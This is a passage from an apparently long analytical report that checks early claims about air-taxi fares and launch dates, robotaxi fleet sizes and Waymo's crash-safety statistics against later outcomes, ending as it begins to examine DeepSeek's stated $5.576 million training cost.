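The result does not depend much on the 60% assumption. Lilium's figure would be $4.84 if 40% of the cost were fixed, and $6.30 if 80% were. Joby's published costs allow a rough check. It expected to spend 86 cents per seat-mile, including 43 cents on pilots, aircraft and infrastructure, and "other". If those are the fixed costs, the share is half, and Lilium's figure becomes $5.20.

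AIN calls the $2.25 a cost but lists it among other companies' fares, so Lilium may have meant a fare. In that case, the $15,190 is the aircraft's daily income. The quieter schedule would cut that income by about two-thirds, to $4,860, but would cut costs by only about a fifth.

Lilium's 25 flights add up to ten hours in the air. In a 16-hour working day, that leaves about 14 minutes between flights to unload passengers, recharge and board the next group. Joby allowed six minutes between flights. A 24-mile flight at Joby's planned speed of 165 mph takes just under nine minutes, so 40 flights with six-minute stops take nearly ten hours. With 15-minute stops, about 25 flights would fit in the same ten hours.

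Filling 4.5 of 6 seats is also hard because commuters mostly travel one way in the morning and the other way in the evening, so an aircraft that leaves full may come back half empty. With half-empty return flights, every outward flight would have to be full to reach the 75% Lilium assumed.

### A seat, a car or a journey

Even when two companies agree about the aircraft, they can publish very different numbers by choosing different units. Joby's plan gave a cost of 86 cents per seat-mile, or about $1.50 per passenger-mile with 2.3 of four seats filled, and a fare of $3.00. AIN gives that fare as a price per seat-mile, but the arithmetic works only if it means an occupied seat, because 2.3 passengers each paying $3.00 a mile in a four-seat aircraft bring in the $1.73 per seat-mile that Joby expected. Comparing Joby's 86 cents with Archer's $3.30 makes Joby look almost four times cheaper, but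 the first figure is a cost and the second is a fare.

*Apples and oranges*, by the consultancy McKinsey, works through a similar confusion by comparing a hypothetical air taxi with a hypothetical ride-hailing car. The air taxi's $2.50 per mile looks cheaper than the car's $3, but the air taxi's price covers one passenger and counts miles flown, while the car's price covers everyone in it and counts miles of road.

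McKinsey converts both to a price per straight-line mile, which favours the air taxi. It assumes that the road is 33% longer than the direct route, which raises the car's price to $4.00 per direct mile, and that the flight path is 10% longer, which raises the air taxi's to $2.75. In this example, the air taxi is cheaper for someone travelling alone, but two people sharing the car would each pay $2.00 per direct mile, which is less than the air taxi fare.

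Trip length matters as well, because costs such as landing fees are the same for a short flight as for a long one. To adjust for this, McKinsey suggests multiplying the cost per mile by the square root of the original trip length divided by the new one. Lilium's $2.25 on a 60-mile flight would become about $3.56 on Joby's 24-mile flight. This is only a rough adjustment, and McKinsey warns that it gets less reliable as the difference between the distances grows. But it suggests that the company with the lowest advertised figure did not necessarily have the cheapest service.

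None of these units includes the journey to and from the aircraft. Air taxis use vertiports, small sites for landing, charging and boarding, and few passengers will live beside one. *Archer flies electric air taxi 200 miles over San Francisco Bay* (Browning, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Archer flew from Oakland airport to San Francisco's Marina District in about ten minutes. The drive takes 40 to 50 minutes in normal traffic. If a passenger needs 15 minutes to reach the airport, ten to check in and board, and ten to get from the landing site to the final address, the whole journey takes 45 minutes, and the passenger has also paid for two short taxi rides. The flight would still save time on a longer route or at rush hour, when the drive can take over an hour.

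### Two outside estimates

Bjorn Fehrm, an aeronautical engineer who writes for the aviation site Leeham News, modelled air taxis that carry airline passengers between airports and city centres. He estimated that a 30-minute flight would cost the operator just over $200. DroneDJ's *Study questions air taxi cost structures, passenger prices* converted this to $6.67 a minute and concluded that Fehrm's cost was twice Archer's $3.30 a mile.

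That comparison mixes up minutes and miles. An aircraft flying at 150 mph covers two and a half miles in a minute, so $6.67 a minute is about $2.67 a mile. If the $200 is for the whole aircraft, the cost split among three passengers would be 89 cents a mile each. Fehrm's total therefore does little to support the claim that Archer's fare was too low. DroneDJ also treated Archer's $3.30 as an operating cost, although AIN had reported it as a price.

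Fehrm attributed 32% of the cost to batteries, 25% to airport and route fees, 23% to the crew and only 2% to energy. Developers often talked about cheap electricity, but it hardly matters in his model. Joby put charging at about 15% of its costs and the pilot at 26%, so it disagrees with Fehrm about energy but roughly agrees about the crew. Joby's published cost list has no separate line for replacing batteries, which is Fehrm's largest item.

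PwC's *Does eVTOL fly in the UK?* (2026), a larger study of demand, used mobile-phone data on journeys made in Britain in 2023 to assess which of them an air taxi might replace. An earlier PwC model had found that an eVTOL carrying one passenger 8 km would cost society about twice as much as a taxi, counting the value of time, accidents and carbon emissions as well as the fare. Longer trips with more passengers did better. A 42 km flight shared by three people would cost 33% less in total than each of them driving 60 km, though more than three-quarters of that advantage came from the value PwC placed on the time saved.

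In its new study, PwC kept only routes of at least 30 km where flying was faster. Each route also needed enough passengers to keep one aircraft busy, which meant 421 or 514 trips a week depending on the type of service. No route qualified when PwC assumed that 5% of travellers would switch to air taxis, the highest share in its earlier forecast for 2040. One route qualified if 17% switched. If every traveller switched, which PwC calls unrealistic, 205 routes qualified, and they carried 0.05% of all trips.

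Most of the assumptions favoured the aircraft. PwC assumed that each one would operate 13 hours a day, never make an empty return flight, use ideally placed vertiports and cost £3 million, the low end of what the market expects. But the study counted only people who already make a journey, not those who might start because flying was quick. Its starting points were also small neighbourhoods, and a real vertiport would draw passengers from several of them, so the method may miss some routes. Britain has plenty of trains, so it is a poor guide to cities with bad roads and no railway. Even so, adding a few missed routes would not turn 0.05% of trips into the mass market that the low fares implied.

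PwC's study includes only one planned fare for a specific route. EHang reportedly planned to charge about 800 yuan for a 20-minute flight between Shenzhen and Hong Kong. PwC found that the train takes a similar time and costs roughly a tenth as much.

### What had happened by December 2026

The launch dates have all moved, several of them more than once.

| Plan | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
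|---|---|---|
| Uber's service, later Joby's | 2023, then 2024 | First US passengers expected in 2027 |
| Archer's US service | 2025 | 2027 |
| Vertical Aerospace | In operation by 2025 | Certification expected in 2028 |
| Volocopter at the Paris Olympics | 2024 | Demonstrations without passengers |
| Joby's Dubai service | 2026 | First half of 2027 |

PwC reviewed ten developers in July 2026 and found that five had fallen more than a year behind schedule, three had paused or limited their work, and two were on track. Lilium is insolvent and closed in February 2025 when new investment fell through, so no Lilium aircraft will test the $2.25 figure. Volocopter, another German company, also became insolvent and has since been restructured.

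Joby is furthest ahead in the United States. In April 2025 it completed a piloted transition, the change from hovering to flying on the wings. But neither Joby nor any other US eVTOL developer has a type certificate. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, will start training on Joby's aircraft in the first half of 2027. The test flights that count towards the certificate will follow, and usually take six to 18 months. Once those tests begin, Joby may carry paying passengers under a government pilot programme before its aircraft is certified.

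Archer has flown its aircraft, Midnight, in public many times. Its first flight in Los Angeles, on November 21, lasted less than three minutes, according to AIN's *Archer’s Midnight eVTOL Prototype Makes First Flight in Los Angeles* (2026). The prototype used the runway like an ordinary plane, and Archer had yet to make a piloted transition between vertical and forward flight with an aircraft built to its production design. The flight showed that the aircraft can fly through busy airspace, but not that it can work as an air taxi.

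Two days after that flight, Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported that Archer and Beta had begun serving passengers. The flights were made under certificates that allow developers to demonstrate aircraft to prospective customers, and Archer's covers only runway take-offs and landings. Beta's CX300, the model it is certifying first, has no vertical lift. AIN's review of the year says that nobody bought an eVTOL air taxi ticket in 2026, though electric aircraft carried useful cargo, including a genetically modified pig heart.

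Browning (2026) reports in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* that the first two of Dubai's four planned sites have approval, but flights must wait for Joby's aircraft and the remaining permits. Christou (2026) reports in *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* that the city's transport authority plans to start with two aircraft between Dubai Marina and the airport. Even if each made the 40 flights a day that Joby assumed in 2021, with 2.3 passengers per flight, the two aircraft would carry only 184 people a day. Archer once planned to launch in the United Arab Emirates as early as 2025, and earlier in 2026 it still hoped to start in Dubai that year. Cecutta expects the first approvals there to cover only restricted routes away from dense neighbourhoods.

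China has come closest to a paid service. EHang's pilotless two-seater has a type certificate, and its operators have permission to carry people. PwC describes EHang as the one company carrying paying passengers, on sightseeing flights. But the following month, 大皖新闻's *科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026) reported that, according to the operator in the city of Hefei, its trial flights were mainly for invited clients and media, and the public could not yet buy tickets. Those flights take off and land at the same place, so they are more like sightseeing rides than taxi trips. 闫's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) reports that in September an EHang executive still described the flights as preparation for future commercial operations. Some invited clients may have paid, but there was no sign of open ticket sales.

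### Defence work

Several developers have turned to military customers. In August 2026 Joby bought Resonant Sciences, a defence technology company, for $500 million. Archer bought Insitu, a Boeing subsidiary, and took over Wisk, Boeing's air taxi developer. Aboulafia (2026), an aviation analyst and long-standing critic of air taxis, estimates in his *July/August 2026 Letter* that Insitu brings in around $200 million a year, while Archer previously earned almost nothing. He argues that the people who promised a trillion-dollar market no longer seem to believe in it, because they are spending their scarce cash on something else.

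The purchases also have a more favorable explanation. Cecutta thinks military and cargo work could fund developers until they can carry passengers, and Joby still plans to add its aircraft to a New York helicopter service in 2027. Both explanations fit the purchases, but revenue from Resonant or Insitu doesn't show whether an air taxi can make money, so a forecaster should leave it out when judging the 2021 plans.

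### The developers' explanation

Developers say the delays come from certification and financing, not from the aircraft or a lack of customers. Joby's chief policy officer, Greg Bowles, has tied the company's first commercial flights to FAA testing. EHang gave the most explicit defence when it withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for 2026. According to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), its chief executive Hu Huazhi said regulators had become more cautious after a June accident involving an unrelated light aircraft with a pilot. He insisted that nothing was wrong with demand, technology or safety.

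This is partly convincing. EHang already had its certificates and could not control the timing of the last approval. PwC agrees that regulation has not kept pace with developers' business plans. Lilium closed because it ran out of money. But certification is also a test of the aircraft. Archer has not yet made a transition flight, and it cannot blame the FAA for that. Developers also chose to publish dates that depended on a regulator, as Future Meat did with its planned launch, and they left little room for delay.

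The explanation also concerns only the dates, not whether the fares were right, because a certified aircraft could still fly with empty seats or stop for too long between flights. Joby's finance chief, Matt Field, said in 2021 that early prices would be closer to those of Uber Black, Uber's premium car service, and would fall as Joby's service grew. That growth requires many aircraft, many vertiports and enough passengers to keep them busy, and investors have to pay for most of it before anyone knows whether the low fare will cover the cost.

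## Robotaxis came late, so what did the early claims get wrong?

Unlike air taxis, robotaxis are now in service. By November 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The companies that promised robotaxis in the late 2010s correctly predicted that cars would one day carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they were wrong about the dates and fleet sizes and said little about the people who would still have to help the cars. Waymo's later safety claims have held up much better, although the exact percentage reduction in crashes depends on how one counts human crashes.

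### How many cars, and when?

In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced a robotaxi based on the electric Jaguar I-PACE. In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), Waymo promised up to 20,000 of them "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave more exact dates, saying the cars would join Waymo's driverless fleet from 2020 and that it would build up to 20,000 in the first two years of production.

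In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars, according to Brooks. It had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and planned to build about 2,000 more with Magna, a car-parts supplier. Together they make up less than a fifth of 20,000. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million.

The missing cars explain only part of the shortfall. The claim of a million daily trips from 20,000 cars required 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, including time for charging, cleaning and driving empty to the next passenger. In spring 2025 Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid trips a week from its fleet of about 1,500, or about 24 per car per day. At that rate, 20,000 cars would make about 476,000 trips a day, less than half the number claimed. Joby also assumed heavy use when it planned 40 flights a day for each air taxi.

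Neither company literally broke its word, because 1,500 cars is within "up to 20,000" and Jaguar Land Rover called the million trips "potential". But a million trips was what a complete, always busy fleet could do, and many readers in 2018 would have taken it as a forecast.

Tesla made a bolder claim in April 2019, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that Tesla had sold or would soon sell to ordinary drivers, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis. Brooks recalls that this prospect persuaded many buyers to pay extra for the software. Tesla had the cars but not the software to make them taxis, and no Tesla was working as a driverless taxi in 2020.

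Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October, Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling it, to about 60. He had also named six other cities for 2025, including Phoenix and Miami, but Brooks found no Tesla robotaxis operating in any of them when the year ended. In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still described Tesla's taxis as having a person on board or in a car following behind.

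Cruise, owned by General Motors, came closer to succeeding. In late 2017 GM said it would launch robotaxis in dense American cities in 2019, and in 2021 it told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise missed the 2019 date but became the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. Then, in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, including this one. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

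| Claim | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GM: Cruise robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | 2017 | Service began years late; GM closed it in December 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars, about a million trips a day | 2018 | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025; about 71,000 rides a day in November 2026 |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | None in 2020; about 30 supervised cars in 2025 |
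| Tesla: 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Musk cut the target to about 60 within weeks |

Anyone who concluded from these failures that robotaxis would never arrive was also wrong. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Across all its cities, Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so about four-fifths of the driving took place in those last 18 months. A forecaster in 2023 would have seen years of missed dates, one company in disgrace and a small service in a few cities, with little sign of how fast that service was about to grow.

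### A near-perfect drive in 2014

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He described a ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 that was basically perfect. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix. Demonstrations go back much further than 2014, since a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986.

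Karpathy describes the years in between as a march of "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. In his experience, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, and Tesla gained two or three in his five years there. These are his impressions rather than measurements, but they explain how a car can drive perfectly for a visitor and still be many years from carrying the public.

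An intervention is a moment when a person has to help the car. Suppose that each mile needs either one intervention or none, independently of the other miles. The table shows how likely a car would be to complete a ten-mile demonstration without help, and how often people would have to step in if a fleet drove four million miles a week. Waymo's cars drove roughly that much each week in spring 2026, since Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total as over 220 million miles through March.

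| Miles without an intervention | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Chance of a perfect ten-mile drive | Interventions a week across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 35% | 400,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 40,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99% | 4,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 400 |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99.99% | 40 |

A car that needs help once every hundred miles would complete a ten-mile ride without help for about nine visitors in ten. A car a thousand times more reliable would do so for nearly all of them, so a visitor can learn almost nothing from one ride about which car it was. A company whose fleet drives four million miles a week would have to handle 40,000 interventions a week with the first car and 40 with the second.

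The table also suggests why the work doesn't get easier. If a car needs help once every 100 miles, engineers can collect 30 failures to study in about 3,000 miles of driving, but if it needs help once every 100,000 miles, they need three million. The remaining failures are also likely to involve unusual situations, such as a junction where the traffic lights have gone out, and fixing one may not help with the next.

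An "intervention" can mean several things, which makes published rates hard to compare. An employee in the driver's seat may grab the wheel to prevent a crash. Someone in an office may respond to a request sent by a stopped car, or a worker may walk over and shut its door. Removing the employee from the driver's seat ends only the first kind of intervention.

### The people behind a driverless car

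In remote assistance, people at a distance advise or direct a driverless car when it is stuck or unsure, whereas in remote driving they operate the steering and brakes. Waymo says its cars contact a human agent for more information in difficult or unusual situations, and that this has helped it expand safely. The company also says an outside audit found that the programme follows good industry practice and that the system counts as autonomous.

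Public data make it hard to tell how much human help the cars get. The federal crash reports do not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Teoh and colleagues found that every crash in the category for remote operators or assistants came from Cruise, and that Waymo's driverless crashes were all listed as having no operator, although Waymo uses remote assistance too. Cruise admitted after its accident that people had been stepping in a few percent of the time. Waymo has not published a rate, but Brooks says the common belief is once every few miles.

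Brooks describes the people who support Waymo's cars. Passengers can call customer agents, and a separate team can give the car instructions, such as to turn left instead of trying to turn right. Gig workers on an app called Honk earn around $20 for small tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Other workers clean the cars and plug them in. A taxi driver's pay covers all of this work, so nobody counts it separately.

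Whether this help makes robotaxis uneconomic depends on how often the cars need it. Suppose a car sends a request every five miles and a person takes 30 seconds to answer. A fleet driving four million miles a week would send 800,000 requests, which would take about 6,700 hours to answer. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would need about 267,000 hours to cover the same distance. Remote staff would therefore work 2.5% as many hours as the drivers, or 5% if they spent half their time waiting. Waymo could need help quite often and still save most of the cost of a driver, although it would also have to pay for cleaning, charging and repairs.

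But an average of one request every five miles doesn't show the days when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Drivers there must treat a junction with dark lights as an all-way stop. Stationary Waymos blocked many busy junctions that evening.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before going ahead. It had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but the outage caused what Waymo called "a concentrated spike in these requests", and staff could not answer them quickly enough. Waymo paused the service that night, told the cars to pull over, and said it would update them to recognise a power cut and proceed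 more decisively.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten, so cars hardly have to wait. If a power cut raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting for an answer, some of them in the middle of a junction. A single test drive could not have exposed this problem, because it appears only when hundreds of cars meet the same difficulty at once.

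Brooks found Waymo's explanation worrying. He thought the confirmation step was a safety feature left over from testing, and that Waymo was removing it to solve a staffing problem. He also objected to Waymo's plan to give more training to police and firefighters, who would have more urgent work in an earthquake. Waymo argues that a check which made sense for a small fleet had become a hazard for a large one. Both may be right, and the test is whether the updated cars handle the next power cut well. Waymo's traffic problems have continued, and Brooks reports that its cars caused jams lasting several hours in the north of San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when crowds came to watch the fireworks.

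He complains more broadly that people were promised cars that drive themselves, but the cars they got rely on hidden human help. He contrasts them with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without remote staff, though a warehouse is a much easier place to operate than a city street. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. He accepts that Waymo now runs something that looks and feels like such a service in San Francisco, but he does not count his prediction as wrong, because people are still involved and Waymo chooses the exact stopping places.

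How wrong the early claims were depends on what people expected. Passengers who wanted a taxi without a driver got one a few years late. Investors who expected labour costs to disappear cannot tell how far they have fallen, because Waymo does not publish how often people help its cars or how many people it employs to do so. People who expected to buy a family car that could drive itself anywhere, which Brooks says is what "self-driving car" originally meant, still cannot buy one. Tesla is more responsible for that last disappointment, since Waymo's 2018 announcement was about a taxi service.

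### Off the freeway again

By November 2025 Waymo was offering trips on stretches of two freeways near San Francisco to customers who had signed up. On May 19, 2026 it withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. It later resumed freeway trips, but on November 11 California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while city rides continued.

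Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, with no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, but they make it harder for an unsure Waymo car to stop and wait for advice, as it often can on a city street. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 950 feet in the ten seconds that a quick answer might take, and stopping in a lane is dangerous. Reliability on one kind of road doesn't carry over to another, so a company may have to redo some of the work of making its cars reliable. Readers can't tell from an announcement that a service "operates in Los Angeles" or "covers 260 square miles" whether its cars can use the freeways there, which may determine whether the service is useful for long trips.

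### Safer than which drivers?

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, which comes to 841 fewer crashes. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Waymo's counts include crashes where another driver was at fault.

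The human benchmark is harder to calculate than the Waymo figure, because Waymo records every mile its cars drive and every contact they make, while many human crashes are never recorded. Waymo's researchers start with police reports and mileage from the counties where its cars run. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles there.

They then adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose that people have eight injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If 10% of human driving takes place in the centre, the city's average is 2.6. If a robotaxi company does 60% of its driving there, weighting the human rates by the company's mileage in each area gives a benchmark of 5.6. If its cars have 1.4 crashes per million miles, the reduction is 46% against the unweighted average and 75% against the weighted one.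 The weighted benchmark is fairer because it compares the cars with people driving in the same places, but it also raises the reported reduction, so the quality of the local data matters.

Waymo's results by city show how much the benchmark matters.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
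| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's cars crash at a similar rate in Phoenix and San Francisco. The reduction compared with human drivers is much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high.

The choice of unit also matters. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate as its human benchmark. This favours the company, but here it is also the correct choice, because a robotaxi fleet counts every crash its own cars are in and divides by only its own miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had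 one crash in 100 miles.

Robotaxi and human crash records also differ in how severe a crash must be to appear in them. For most of this period, robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, while people rarely report them to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are more likely to appear in both sets of records.

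The federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68 to get its human benchmark of 3.77. The police records alone would give a benchmark of about 2.56 and a reduction of 74%. Waymo concedes that reporting probably varies from city to city and that a national estimate may not fit the places where it operates. But it makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, and its cars do at least as well on both.

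IIHS checked the result another way. Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower.

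The result depends heavily on that judgment. The researchers felt confident that a person would have reported 25 of the 64 crashes, and marked the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one. Counting all 372 crashes its driverless cars had on public roads, including scrapes, would make it 83% higher. The last comparison isn't fair, but a hostile reader could produce it from unaltered official data.

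Waymo and IIHS report similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but use very different human benchmarks. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, in the IIHS study, put it at 1.49. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and theirs is 1.27. They did not correct for unreported crashes or weight the figures towards the busiest districts, and they covered the whole urban area around the city. They also excluded Waymo's minor crashes, which lowered its rate to 0.28. The two studies cover different periods, so the nearly identical percentages are partly luck. But both found a large reduction despite using different human benchmarks and counting Waymo's crashes differently, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

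The IIHS result varied by city. For all crashes that a person would have reported, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though the data there covered very few miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* calls the results "encouraging signs for the future of driverless vehicles".

### What critics dispute

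One objection is that many Waymos are empty when they crash, so there is nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Among the cars with passengers, 45% were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 19% of the empty ones. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, Waymo would have had roughly 40% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. This is a rough estimate because the numbers are small.

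Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Its airbag results are about as good as its injury results, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel that benefit.

A second dispute is about the human benchmark, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A robotaxi can therefore beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring the change from how people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, using insurance claims over 25 million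 miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles account for little of the gap.

Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. The IIHS researchers largely agree. Companies had filed several reports for some crashes and blacked out parts of many accounts. The researchers also expect their method to become unworkable as fleets grow. Waymo does publish the mileage and crash lists that outsiders need to repeat its calculations. Quartz notes that analysts have raised another limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand.

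The results also cover only Waymo on city streets, so they don't yet show that robotaxis in general are safer than people. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable accident rate for them. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents in Austin by October 2025, with a fleet of about 30 cars and an employee in each, but that number means little without the mileage.

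### Deaths are too rare to count quickly

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the time, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

The calculation assumes a driverless car exactly as dangerous as a human driver. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost the same as e^(−rn) when r is very small. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer, a company must drive so many miles without a death that equally dangerous cars would do so only 5% of the time. That happens when rn reaches 3.0, because e^(−3.0) is about 0.05. Dividing 3.0 by the human rate of 1.09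 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles without a death.

RAND estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, less than half a percent of that distance. When companies were promising robotaxi fleets for 2019 and 2020, none could have shown from its own driving that its cars would save lives. They could only argue that it was likely, because computers do not drink or fall asleep.

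Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to RAND's figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but Waymo's own method counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

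RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including freeways and motorcycles. The IIHS data allow a closer match. In Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles away from freeways, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. If Waymo's cars had been in one or none, that would be fairly strong evidence of an improvement, while two would fall just short of the usual statistical standard. Changing the baseline greatly reduces the miles needed for an answer, so a company that announces a result on deaths will need to say which baseline it used.

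Waymo has not made that claim. It says it has too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone, and combines them with serious injuries. Its percentages for the combined category imply about three crashes, against an expected 58. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation copies the way people react.

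Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer than showing that it is lower than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a rate like the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which it would be involved in about 96 deaths. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 40 years to cover that distance. Its mileage is growing quickly, but it keeps changing its software, so some of those miles would have been driven by older versions that behaved differently.

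## What is left out when an AI company says something is cheap?

When AI companies say something is cheap, they may mean the cost of training a model, the price of a token or the cost of a finished task. Training costs usually leave out earlier research. Token prices don't show how many tokens a job takes, and task costs often leave out the labor of checking the work and redoing it when it fails. Even so, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast, according to both the companies and outside measurements.

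### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

A model learns during a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips called GPUs process huge amounts of text. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and itemised the cost of training it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
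| Main run, learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said right after giving the total that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters.

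The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. At $1.50 an hour the same run would cost $4.2 million, and at $3 it would cost $8.4 million. Rent is a reasonable way to price a run that used the chips for less than two months, but a newcomer who had to buy them would need far more money to start. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy if each cost $30,000 with its share of the servers.

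The number spread without the condition that it covered only "official training". On January 27, 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) carried a report from the news agency AFP. According to the report, DeepSeek said it "spent only $5.6 million developing its model", which the report called peanuts beside the billions that American companies had put into AI. Most readers would take "developing" to include the research.

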